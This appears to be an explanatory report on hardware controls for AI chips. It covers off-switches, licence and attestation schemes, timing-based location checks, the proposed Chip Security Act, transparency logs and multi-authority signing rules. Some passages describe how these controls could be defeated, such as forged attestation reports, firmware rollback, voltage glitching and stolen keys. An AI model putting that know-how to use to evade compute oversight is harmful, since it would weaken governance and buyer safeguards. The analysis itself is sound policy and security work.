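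The main proposals cover data-centre AI chips, so a fault shared by every chip would be considerably less dangerous than if they also covered the Nvidia processors in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Nvidia's chips already have a single point of failure, because they accept any firmware signed with the company's key. Someone who stole that key could do at least as much harm as someone who stole a licence key for an off-switch. An off-switch would still add another single point of failure. Spreading the enforcement circuits across the chip, as Petrie proposes, doesn't remove it if every circuit obeys the same authoriser's key.

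The prediction that attackers will find the switch is most persuasive for a hidden one. A backdoor that relies on secrecy fails as soon as somebody discovers it, and the chip's owners can't guard against it because they don't know it is there. An attacker who knows how a published licence scheme works still needs the private key or a mistake in the design. Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes before an attacker exploits them.

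Even so, publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a flaw in time. Reber cites Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in ordinary processors, as an example of governments and industry working together to remove a danger. Researchers disclosed them in 2018, when some of the affected designs were about two decades old. That delay supports Nvidia's warning about adding complexity to chips, but it also weakens Nvidia's assurance about its own products, because a maker can be wrong about what its chips allow without knowing it.

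Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and rejects the comparison with "find my phone", which is optional and under the user's control. But a buyer can consent to a declared switch if the seller explains it before the sale and the buyer has a real alternative. Nvidia's software for dividing a processor among virtual machines already works this way, reducing performance when it cannot obtain a licence.

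But if the law requires every advanced chip to have a switch, or one company dominates the market, a buyer may have to accept the switch or go without the chip. A hospital that rents computing power has not agreed to anything with the chip's authoriser, and neither has the owner of a second-hand chip. A regulator could reasonably disregard a smuggler's consent, but the switch would also be in honest buyers' chips.

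To conclude that no chip should have a switch, Nvidia would also need to weigh the drawbacks against the benefits, which its post does not do. If a switch could stop a catastrophe, some added risk might be worth accepting. Sastry and colleagues took roughly that position, reserving such mechanisms for cases of extremely high expected harm. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing a required switch, which could drive away foreign customers. Its argument is convincing against hidden switches and against rushing a declared one into use, but it does not show that a well-tested, published switch could never be justified.

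### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority to tap a line could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. This required the chip to send a short block of data with each call, containing the chip's identity and the call's encrypted key.

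In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way around the government's wiretap access in the Clipper chip. The access relied on a block of data sent with each encrypted communication. The receiving chip checked this block with a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks and, in under an hour, find one that passed the check but was useless to investigators. The user could then communicate with strong encryption without the government being able to listen.

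The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users escape government control, but it did not let strangers listen to their calls. The equivalent failure in a remote off-switch is the one regulators fear, where the switch doesn't work when properly ordered. Nvidia's account instead says that researchers found flaws through which "malicious parties" could tamper with the software. Clipper is weaker evidence that hackers will seize a built-in control, although the store of keys would have been a tempting target.

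Nvidia's claim that Clipper undermined users' confidence is better supported. Few people outside government bought the chip, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years. Yet the government had announced the access mechanism, so Clipper was never a hidden backdoor, although its encryption algorithm was secret. An off-switch could meet the same distrust if its general design is public but its details are secret.

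### Published designs and outside reviews

If a maker publishes a chip's design, anyone can search it for a second switch. This is already possible for small security components. OpenTitan, a project that Google and the non-profit lowRISC launched with partners in 2019, publishes the circuit designs for a complete root-of-trust chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together developed Caliptra, a published root-of-trust design that makers can include in larger data-centre chips. Nvidia has therefore already accepted public scrutiny of one part of a chip.

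The Caliptra block is a tiny part of the chip, so a buyer could find nothing wrong in it and still know nothing about the billions of transistors around it. Published circuit descriptions also leave out some physical detail, such as the factory's own layouts for standard parts, which manufacturers usually keep confidential.

Petrie and Aarne point out that spreading security circuits through a chip helps them resist attackers but also makes them harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest keeping their guarantee processor in separate blocks, whose design the maker could publish while keeping the rest of the chip secret. An auditor could then check the declared switch closely, but the secret part of the chip could still contain an undeclared one.

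A maker that won't publish its design can let independent reviewers study it in confidence, but their conclusions cover only what they were allowed to see. The US government let five outside cryptographers study Clipper's secret algorithm in 1993, and they found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. They may well have been right, but the flaw Blaze found the next year was in a different part of the system. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of what the reviewers did not see.

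### Firmware that outsiders can rebuild

Programmers write firmware as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary file that the chip runs. The maker could publish harmless source code and ship a binary with something extra in it. A reproducible build lets outsiders detect this. The maker publishes the source code with exact instructions for compiling it, and outsiders follow them and compare their binary with the maker's, leaving aside the digital signature. If the two match, the maker's binary came from the published source code.

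The inspectors in Banbury lacked this link between the source code and the product, and Nvidia's customers mostly lack it too. Nvidia publishes source code for part of its Linux driver, but supplies the main firmware that runs on its processors as signed binaries.

A match does not show that the source code is harmless. A capable programmer can disguise a backdoor as an ordinary mistake, and reviewers may overlook it. Rebuilding also doesn't cover the start-up code fixed in the silicon or components whose makers don't take part. The buyer needs separate evidence that the chip is running the file that outsiders checked. Fleet Intelligence offers some, but it relies on an attestation service that Nvidia runs, so the buyer still has to trust Nvidia.

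### Taking chips apart

A laboratory can check the silicon itself by removing a chip's layers one at a time, photographing each under an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design files, but this process destroys the chip.

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this method in 2023. One team made 40 small changes to the design files of four real chips, and another team found 37 of the resulting mismatches between files and chips. The three it missed were all in the newest chip, which was made with 28-nanometre technology and had the smallest features. The search also raised several hundred false alarms among about 1.5 million circuit cells.

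This is encouraging for small security chips but less so for AI processors. The H100 is made with a far more advanced process and has finer features and many more transistors than any of the four. Some sabotage may not alter the visible layout. In 2013 Becker and colleagues showed how a factory could weaken a random number generator by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which ordinary imaging doesn't reveal. Later researchers detected such changes with specialised microscopy, but this took more work on each chip.

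### How many chips to test

Because imaging destroys the chip, a buyer can test only a sample. Suppose somebody at the factory or in transit has altered 1% of a large shipment. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that 300 chips are all unaltered is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The buyer has a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. At $30,000 a chip, the buyer would destroy $9 million worth of hardware before paying the laboratory.

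Rarer alterations need larger samples. If one chip in 1,000 is altered, the buyer must test about 3,000 to have the same 95% chance of finding one. If a shipment of 100,000 contains a single altered chip, the buyer must test 95,000. Sampling therefore helps detect large-scale tampering but does almost nothing to protect one particular machine. It suits a regulator who fears that a factory has left the lock out of many chips. In a batch of a million, 1% is 10,000 chips, which is the scale of unauthorised use that Petrie's design aims to prevent.

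Even a small share of chips with an undeclared off-switch could matter to a buyer. Large training runs need thousands of chips to work together for months, so if 100 chips in a cluster of 10,000 stopped at once, they could interrupt the whole run.

The calculation assumes that the buyer picks the chips at random. If the supplier picks them, it can send 300 clean ones. It also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only half, the chance of finding no altered chips in 300 tests rises from 5% to about 22%, and the buyer needs around 600 tests to bring it back to 5%.

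Testing more chips reduces the risk of missing a rare alteration, but it doesn't help to find a hidden function that the maker has put into every chip. The factory prints each chip from the same set of patterns, so all 300 samples will contain the function and look alike. If the function is also in the design files, the pictures will match those too. A laboratory that doesn't recognise the function in the first chip will miss it in the other 299 for the same reason.

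In the H20 dispute, China feared that Nvidia had designed a switch into the whole product line. Comparing H20s with one another could not have shown whether it had, and comparing them with Nvidia's files would have helped only if somebody trustworthy had understood the files.

### Updates after the sale

Even if a buyer could confirm that a chip has no undeclared switch on the day it arrives, the maker could add one later through a signed firmware update. Nvidia's statement that its chips have no kill switch, even if true today, therefore gives a buyer little assurance about next year, particularly if a government orders a change.

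A buyer who refuses all updates keeps the firmware they checked but leaves known security flaws unfixed. China's Ministry of State Security advised organisations worried about foreign backdoors to update their operating systems regularly, which helps against outside attackers but increases reliance on the supplier. A buyer who accepts an update may be unable to go back to the audited version, because the protection that stops attackers from installing older firmware also stops owners.

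Owners would have even less choice with a guarantee processor that stops the chip unless they install regular updates. Petrie and colleagues would also make the interval between updates adjustable, so whoever controls the updates could shorten the time owners have to examine each one.

One safeguard is to make the chip require two signatures on its firmware, the maker's and the owner's. Caliptra's design already allows for both on Caliptra's own firmware. Extending this to all the firmware on a board would let a buyer block an unwanted off-switch, but also one that a regulator wanted, so a regulator trying to control smuggled chips would probably not accept it.

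Ideally, the chip would also reject any update that added an undeclared way to stop it, no matter who had signed the update. Petrie and colleagues conclude that restricting future updates is probably infeasible in early versions of their system. Part of the difficulty is that no general method can determine what every possible program will do, so each update would need to come with a proof that it obeys a precisely written rule. Somebody would have to write that rule correctly before the chip was sold, and "must not stop legitimate work" is not precise enough for a machine to check. Later updates would also have to be unable to change the rule. Petrie and Aarne allow for updates that change the conditions for accepting further updates, which would let the parties who approve changes remove the protection.

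Until somebody solves this, buyers have to rely on limits on who can approve an update, and those limits can also fail. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who disturb a chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept firmware that nobody signed. The attack requires access to the hardware, so it matters to buyers who handles the chips during shipping and repair.

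### What a contract could require meanwhile

A buyer can put into a contract some of what engineers cannot yet build into a chip. Reasonable terms would include:

- **A full declaration.** The seller lists every means by which anyone outside the buyer's organisation could stop or slow the equipment, including through drivers, power controllers and network parts. "No kill switch" is too vague, because the parties may later disagree about whether a licence check counts.
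- **Separate promises about the present and the future.** The seller warrants that the delivered equipment has no undeclared off-switch, and separately that it will not add one by update without the buyer's written consent.
- **Time to examine updates.** The buyer receives each update some weeks before having to install it, with a description of what changed and, where possible, the means to rebuild it. Urgent security fixes need a shorter period. Declining an update for a stated time should not end the buyer's technical support.
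- **Random testing.** The buyer, or a laboratory it appoints, chooses chips from the delivered stock and may destroy them. The contract settles in advance who pays for the chips and who sees the confidential design files.
- **Notice of government demands.** The seller tells the buyer about any order to add or use an off-switch, as far as the law allows.

The last term is the weakest, since a government can order a company to keep silent. A breach would also be hard to prove, for the same reasons that a hidden switch is hard to find. The buyer should therefore ask the seller to preserve the source code and signing records for every release, so that investigators can examine them if chips later stop without explanation.

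Large cloud companies might obtain such terms, but a small buyer competing for scarce chips probably could not unless a regulator made them standard. Any buyer can take some precautions alone, such as keeping the chips off outside networks and watching for unexpected traffic. Keeping the chips off outside networks would block a hidden switch that waits for a signal over the internet, but not one that runs on a timer, and it would not help if the chip needs licences to keep running.

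## What running chips and licence records can prove

Even a thorough check of a chip's design can't show what the chip is doing a year after the sale. To know that, buyers and regulators need evidence from the running chip and from the authoriser that issues its licences. Most of this evidence consists of signed statements, which prove who signed them much more reliably than they prove that their contents are true.

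### How a chip reports on itself

Nvidia's H100 can already produce an attestation, in four steps:

1. At the factory, Nvidia gives the chip its own private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. Each time the chip starts, permanent code in the silicon checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware before running it. The chip also computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character.
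3. An outside checker sends the chip a new random number. The chip puts this number and the hashes into a report, and signs it with a key that traces back to the one from the factory.
4. The checker confirms that Nvidia issued the certificate and has not cancelled it, then compares the hashes with those that Nvidia publishes for each firmware version.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old report. If everything matches, the checker knows that the holder of a key certified by Nvidia signed the report just now, and that the firmware listed in it is a version Nvidia released.

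The checker still doesn't know whether that firmware is harmless. If Nvidia had released a version with a hidden off-switch, the hashes would still match. The checker also has to trust Nvidia to certify only keys that are inside real chips. If Nvidia certified a key on an ordinary computer, whoever ran that computer could sign any report they liked. A buyer therefore learns a good deal from an attestation if they suspect a reseller or repair shop, but little if they suspect Nvidia itself.

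Attestation also covers only chips that send reports. A smuggled chip in a disconnected building sends none, and neither does a broken chip or one in storage.

A further weakness of reports on how much work a chip has done is that the number could be wrong even if a signature proves that the chip reported it. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory access and power use, which a regulator could adapt to detect large training runs. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

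### Old firmware and forged reports

A maker's signature on old firmware stays valid even after the maker finds a flaw in that firmware. Suppose version 6 has a flaw that lets an owner skip the licence check, and version 7 fixes it. Without further protection, an owner could install version 7, satisfy an inspector and then go back to version 6. Chips prevent this by storing a minimum version number that can be raised but never lowered, for example by burning tiny fuses. Once the minimum is 7, the chip rejects version 6 despite its valid signature.

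This doesn't help with an owner who never installs version 7. Attestation does, because the regulator can see the old version in the report and refuse to renew the licence until the owner updates. But whoever decides which versions are acceptable can also force new firmware on a buyer who would rather examine it first.

Reports can also be false. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail on the security features of server processors. With equipment costing under $1,000, they read the traffic between a processor and its memory and recovered the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. Forged reports then passed as genuine, even though the machines were fully up to date. The researchers also used the stolen keys to undermine the protection of Nvidia AI chips attached to such servers, but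 they did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip.

Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise protection against attackers with physical access. That limit is reasonable for a bank renting computers from a reputable cloud company, but much more serious for a regulator, because the person most likely to cheat is the machine's owner, who has physical access to it.

Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because complete resistance to tampering is unrealistic. But a regulator working remotely cannot detect a forged report that passes every remote check, so this standard requires someone to inspect the machines in person in at least some data centres.

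### Who needs proof from whom

Today attestation mostly protects people who rent chips. Before a bank processes confidential data on a cloud company's H100, it can ask for a report confirming that the chip's security features are on. A regulator could use the same report to check whether the chip's owner is obeying the rules.

Buyers of chips with an off-switch need the authoriser to prove how it stores its signing key, who can use the key, and what would make it refuse a licence. Buyers already know which chips they have and where, but they can't see any of these things for themselves.

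An authoriser could provide some of this proof with an attestation of its own. It could keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without releasing the key. The module could run published software that renews every licence unless named officials have signed an order to stop. The module would attest to a hash of the software it runs, and buyers could compare that with the hash of the published version.

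This would make it hard for one employee to quietly drop a customer's chips from the renewal list, but it would not show that the officials had a good reason for an order. Buyers would also need evidence that the key had never existed outside the module, usually from witnesses who watched the authoriser generate it. They would have to trust the module's manufacturer too, just as a regulator who relies on an H100's report has to trust Nvidia.

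### Cutting a report down to yes or no

A full report often contains more than the checker needs. A regulator enforcing a limit on training computation needs to know whether a developer exceeded it, but the exact amount used could help a competitor estimate what the developer is building. Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors combine detailed records from many chips and release only a general claim, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation.

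| Report | What the full version reveals | Yes-or-no version | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which chip it is, and so who bought it | It is one of the registered chips | Nobody has extracted a key from a registered chip |
| Firmware | The exact version, and so its known flaws | The version is on the approved list | Whoever keeps the list |
| Computation | The size of a training run | The run was below the limit | An accurate counter |
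| Location | The city or even the building | The chip is in a permitted region | Honest servers and a key that stays in the chip |

Direct anonymous attestation is a cryptographic method that lets a device prove it belongs to a group of certified devices without revealing which one it is. Makers of security chips for personal computers adopted it in the 2000s. The anonymity is a drawback for regulators because it can also hide a thief who has extracted a device's key, so such schemes need a way to block a key once someone discovers the theft.

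Yes-or-no answers protect the owner only if the checker can't choose the questions freely. If a regulator can ask whether a training run was below any limit it names, each answer can halve the range of possible figures, and 20 questions can narrow it to about a millionth of its original width. The parties would need to fix the limit in advance and make the chip refuse other questions.

Simplifying the answer also means the checker has to trust more of the equipment that produces it. A checker who receives only "yes" can't look through the detailed records for figures that don't add up, so they have to rely on the device that worked out the answer.

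### Checking where a chip is

Location is a harder case because a regulator can use the same measurement to investigate a missing chip with a location report, which leaves the chip running, or to enforce a region lock, which can stop it.

Satellite positioning is a poor basis for either, because chips sit indoors and an owner can feed them false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found timing the most promising method. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Because the message has to go both ways, each millisecond of delay allows at most 150 km between the landmark and the chip.

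If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply in less than 17 milliseconds. The regulator can therefore rule out Guangzhou without knowing which building the chip is in.

A slow reply proves much less. The chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the message may have taken a long route. An owner can easily make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem closer without getting the signing key out of the chip. Someone with the key could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Guangzhou. Timing checks therefore fail against the kind of key theft that TEE.fail demonstrated on server processors.

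This uncertainty matters much more for a region lock than for a report. Suppose 100,000 honestly owned chips are each checked once a day, and one check in 1,000 fails because of network trouble. About 100 chips would then fail each day. If failures are only reported, investigators could clear up most of these false leads with a repeat check, but a lock that acts on a single failure would stop all of those chips. A grace period of several days would prevent nearly all of these mistaken shutdowns, but it wouldn't help if a damaged undersea cable delayed checks on every chip in a country for a week.

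#### Hiding which chip is asking

Anonymous queries would make it harder for a landmark's operator to disable one chip by ignoring it. The chip could use a method like direct anonymous attestation to prove that it is registered without giving its number. The operator could still ignore every chip, which people would notice, but could not single one out by its number.

The network address would still give a clue about the owner. People often hide an address by sending messages through relays, but relays add delay, and each extra millisecond loosens the distance limit by 150 km. A data centre could instead send all its queries through one gateway, so the address the landmark receives would identify the site but not the individual machine.

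A regulator looking for smuggled chips needs to know which ones have failed to report. One solution is to split the information between the landmark and a registry. The landmark measures the delay and signs a token without seeing the chip's number, using a blind signature. The chip then shows the token to the registry, which learns that this chip passed but not where it is. The token has to contain the chip's number in hidden form, or an owner could collect tokens with a compliant chip and use them for a smuggled one. Since the landmark can't read the number, the scheme relies on the chip's firmware to put in the right one.

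#### Landmarks run by several states

A landmark's operator could also lie about the delay, and the chip's owner would struggle to prove it. Several governments could each run a landmark near the same data centres. With three landmarks, a region lock that required confirmation from two would protect against one being dishonest or broken. Requiring all three would let any one government stop the chips by not replying, while accepting just one would let any one government vouch for smuggled chips.

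All three would have to be close to the chips for the timing to be useful, which probably means putting foreign governments' servers in the host country. The host would then have physical access to those servers, so they would need protection against tampering too.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US House introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, in May 2025, and a committee later approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism could be:

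- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are still there, from a US-headquartered company or another that Commerce considers reliable;
- timing checks against a trusted landmark, using software or firmware;
- another method that Commerce believes can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in Huizenga's text are statements from companies, not output from chips. Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company, and the rules would not apply to chips in the United States.

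As of December 9, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law, and its final wording may differ from Huizenga's. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip export bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Act was in the negotiated defence bill that Congress released on December 8. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reported on December 9 that both chambers still had to hold final votes. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

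#### Whether the Act rules out an off-switch

Supporters present the Act as a way to find smuggled chips without controlling anyone's computing. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that timing checks need only a software update, can place a chip within about 50 miles, and leave it working normally wherever it goes. Guaranteeing that a chip is within 50 miles is much harder than ruling out that it is in another country. The reply would have to arrive in about half a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to compute it, so the landmark would have to be close by.

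Huizenga's text is weaker than the group's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. It provides that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and Commerce might try to require one under its other export control powers. The text also requires Commerce, within two years, to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, a phrase broad enough to include licences.

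Some policymakers and researchers want to move from tracking chips to locking them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that reliable location reports could let governments deactivate chips found in restricted countries. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster planned a bill with rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. In November 2026, Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said he would propose a stricter law in the new year requiring a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A buyer who accepts location reports should therefore ask for a separate promise that no update will use them to lock the chip.

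The group's assurance on privacy is also only partly right. The group expects companies to keep the location data and notify the government only when they find evidence of smuggling or tampering. But Huizenga's text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip, and require companies to supply the information.

#### What the industry and CSET say

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Nvidia, opposes the Act. In March, SIA (2026) called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushing them into law could damage global trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with NIST before requiring it.

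The claim that location checks may be infeasible now looks weak. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm the account. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already reports chip locations for some customers. The industry has a stronger case when it says that nobody has tested such checks at scale against determined smugglers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls geolocation methods potentially "brittle". The warning about trust is also plausible, since China cited this bill when it summoned Nvidia over the H20.

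The most useful independent assessment is a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which Jacob Feldgoise discusses in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The report compared five kinds of check: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. It found that only physical inspections and timing checks, a form of geolocation, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks.

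Feldgoise described the limits of timing checks as serious, and expected the checks mainly to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. That is a realistic aim, and a check that caught only some smuggled chips could still be worthwhile, since one estimate that Tavenner cites puts the number of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at over 450,000. But catching some smuggled chips would be a poor reason to let the same check stop chips automatically.

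CSET's results also suggest that the Act's options differ greatly in quality. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The version that the committee passed in March, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce's final rule to make companies report chips that failed a check. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may" include that requirement. Without it, investigators might never learn of a failed check.

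### Proving that an authoriser refused a licence

A chip's reports show what it is doing, but buyers and regulators need the authoriser's records to find out why it has lost its licence.

An issued licence carries the authoriser's signature, so the authoriser can't plausibly deny issuing it unless somebody stole the signing key. There is no similar proof of why a licence wasn't issued. If a chip stops, its owner may say that the authoriser refused to renew the licence, while the authoriser says that it never received a request. The missing licence is consistent with both accounts.

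The authoriser could sign a receipt for each request as it arrives, and then have to send either a licence or a signed refusal by a deadline. An owner with a receipt but neither reply could prove to a court that the authoriser had missed the deadline.

An authoriser that wanted to hide a shutdown could also withhold the receipt. The owner therefore needs a way to send the request through an independent party, which records the time and passes it on. The authoriser can still ignore the request, but it can't claim that the owner never made one. A signed refusal should also give a reason that others can challenge, though the signature doesn't show that the reason is true.

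Regulators have the opposite worry, that somebody secretly issued a licence. A government that has agreed to keep certain chips off may want to prove that it hasn't licensed them, and a rival government will want to check. A list of issued licences isn't enough, because the authoriser could have left some out.

### A public log of licences

A transparency log is a public record to which entries can be added but not secretly changed or removed. Web browsers already depend on such logs. A website proves its identity with a certificate from one of many certificate authorities, and Google's Chrome browser rejects new public certificates that come without evidence that they were logged. In 2015, Google found through the logs that the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates, but a further search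 found more than 2,600.

The log's operator computes a 32-byte hash of each entry. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash, called the root, remains. The operator signs the root. Changing any entry would change the root, so anyone who kept an earlier signed root could show that the operator had rewritten the record.

The structure also makes it quick to check that a licence is in the log. With eight entries, the operator needs three rounds of pairing to reach the root. With a billion entries it needs 30, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. To prove that one licence is there, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash from each round:

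30 × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

The checker combines the licence's hash with these 30, one after another, and tests whether the result matches the signed root. The proof is under a kilobyte, and the checker doesn't need the other billion entries.

If the log recorded one entry each time a chip renewed its licence, a million chips renewing twice a day would add a billion entries in about 500 days. If it instead recorded a separate licence for every security block in Petrie's example, it would hold 3.65 trillion entries after five years, but a proof would still need only 42 hashes, or about 1.3 kilobytes.

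#### Proving that a licence is not there

A log in time order can't provide a short proof that an entry is absent, because a checker would have to read every entry. The operator can fix this by keeping a second set of hashes, sorted by chip number. To show that chip 5,002 has no licence this month, it proves that the entries for chips 5,001 and 5,003 are next to each other. This proof takes about two kilobytes. Auditors must regularly rebuild the sorted version from the main log to check that the two match.

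Even if the log contains no licence for a chip, an authoriser could sign one and send it directly to the owner without logging it. The log therefore cannot prove that no usable licence exists unless chips reject any licence that comes without proof of logging.

Petrie's security blocks don't make this check. Adding it would take more circuits in each block, and makers couldn't change blocks they had already built. An update could add the check to firmware licensing, but the maker could remove it the same way, so outsiders would want an attestation that it was still there.

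Compulsory logging would also help expose a stolen signing key, because each forged licence would have to appear in the log before a chip would accept it. The authoriser could compare the log with its own records and find licences it had never issued. If somebody physically defeated a chip's lock, however, the chip would run without a licence and leave no trace in the log.

#### Independent witnesses

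A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log. It could show the regulator one with no licence for a smuggled chip, and use the other to give the chip's owner proof of a licence. Each version would be internally consistent, so neither the regulator nor the owner would find anything wrong unless they compared roots.

Independent witnesses can do this for them. Each witness keeps the last root it saw and signs a new one only if the operator proves that the new log contains everything in the old one. This proof is also about a kilobyte, and the witness never has to read the licences. If chips accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed, the operator can't maintain a second version of the log without the witnesses' help.

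Witnesses would be most convincing if they had conflicting interests, such as a chip buyers' association and universities in rival countries. They also create another way for honest owners' chips to stop, because chips would reject new licences if too many witnesses went offline at once, even if the authoriser was willing to issue them. Requiring signatures from three of five witnesses, for example, would let the system keep working when two failed.

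#### When to publish the details

Many buyers could not accept a fully public log, because anyone could see how many chips each company was running and when it switched on a new cluster. A competitor could use this to guess when a developer had started training its next model.

Delayed publication avoids much of the harm. The operator publishes the hash of each entry immediately and the entry itself some months later. The authoriser can't change the entry in the meantime, because the new version wouldn't match the hash. The operator should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could compute the hashes of likely entries for every known chip number and see which matched.

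The delay shouldn't apply to everyone. An owner whose chips have stopped needs its own entries immediately, and an auditor bound to secrecy may need to see whether the authoriser has refused other owners at the same time. Even the hashes reveal some information, since a sudden rise in their number suggests that somebody has installed many new chips. The operator could hide this by publishing at fixed times and adding dummy entries, as long as the auditor can later confirm that the dummies were not real licences.

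## How many authorities must agree before chips are disabled

A public log can show that an authoriser refused a licence for a bad reason, but the chip still stops. A licence scheme can reduce the risk of such refusals stopping chips by giving several authorities the power to issue licences, so that none of them decides alone.

Such schemes use a k-of-n rule. Each of n authorities has its own private key, and a licence is valid only if at least k of them have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give a few lines of code for this check. They wrote it for updates to a chip's rules, but it would work equally well for licences. The chip checks the signatures one by one, skips any from an unknown signer or a signer it has already counted, and accepts the update when it reaches k valid signatures. If it didn't skip repeats, one authority could sign three times and count as three.

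### Why more signatures can mean less protection

A bank that requires two employees to open its vault makes theft harder, and requiring three would make it harder still. In a licence scheme, however, the signatures keep the chip running, so the more it needs, the fewer authorities have to refuse before it stops. If a licence needs k of n signatures, it takes

n − k + 1

refusals to disable a chip. Someone who wants to run a chip that should be off needs k keys, and could get them by theft or by colluding with the holders.

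These two numbers always add up to n + 1. If the number of authorities stays the same, raising the threshold by one means that a thief needs one more key, but also that a wrongful shutdown needs one refusal fewer. With five authorities, the main choices are:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that disable a chip | Keys needed to run it illicitly | Chance that too few authorities are available |
|---|---|---|---|
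| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 23% |

The last column assumes that each authority is unavailable 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, and that their outages are independent. If one signature is enough, a chip can't renew its licence only when all five authorities are out at once, which has a probability of 0.05⁵. If all five must sign, a single outage is enough, and the probability is 1 − 0.95⁵. For the three-signature rule, the calculation adds the chances that exactly three, four or five authorities are out:

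10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

These are the chances at any one moment, and a chip would stop only if the shortage outlasted its current licence.

Requiring more signatures, by contrast, reduces the risk of theft. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen during the life of the chips, again independently. The chance that a thief gets enough keys is then about 1 in 20 if one signature is sufficient, 1 in 100,000 if three are needed, and 1 in 10 billion if all five are. A threshold in the middle therefore gives good protection against both theft and an accidental shortage of signatures, and adding authorities improves it further. Under a 5-of-9 rule, five authorities must refuse to sign to cause a shutdown, a thief needs five keys to use the chips illicitly, and the chance of an accidental shortage falls to about 0.003%.

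If every government must sign before chips can do certain work, any one of them can disable the chips by refusing to sign. Ansari compares multi-party approval of training runs to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, and suggests that requiring signatures from all or a majority of governments could reduce any one party's power to disable the chips, but this is true only of the majority rule.

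The same arithmetic applies to hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor for the same chip. The chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then unlock the chip through a hidden flaw in its own processor, but either could lock it by making its processor give a wrong output.

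### When authorities are not independent

If three of the five authorities are close allies, a 3-of-5 rule lets them disable any chip by refusing together and license any chip by signing together, and the other two cannot stop them.

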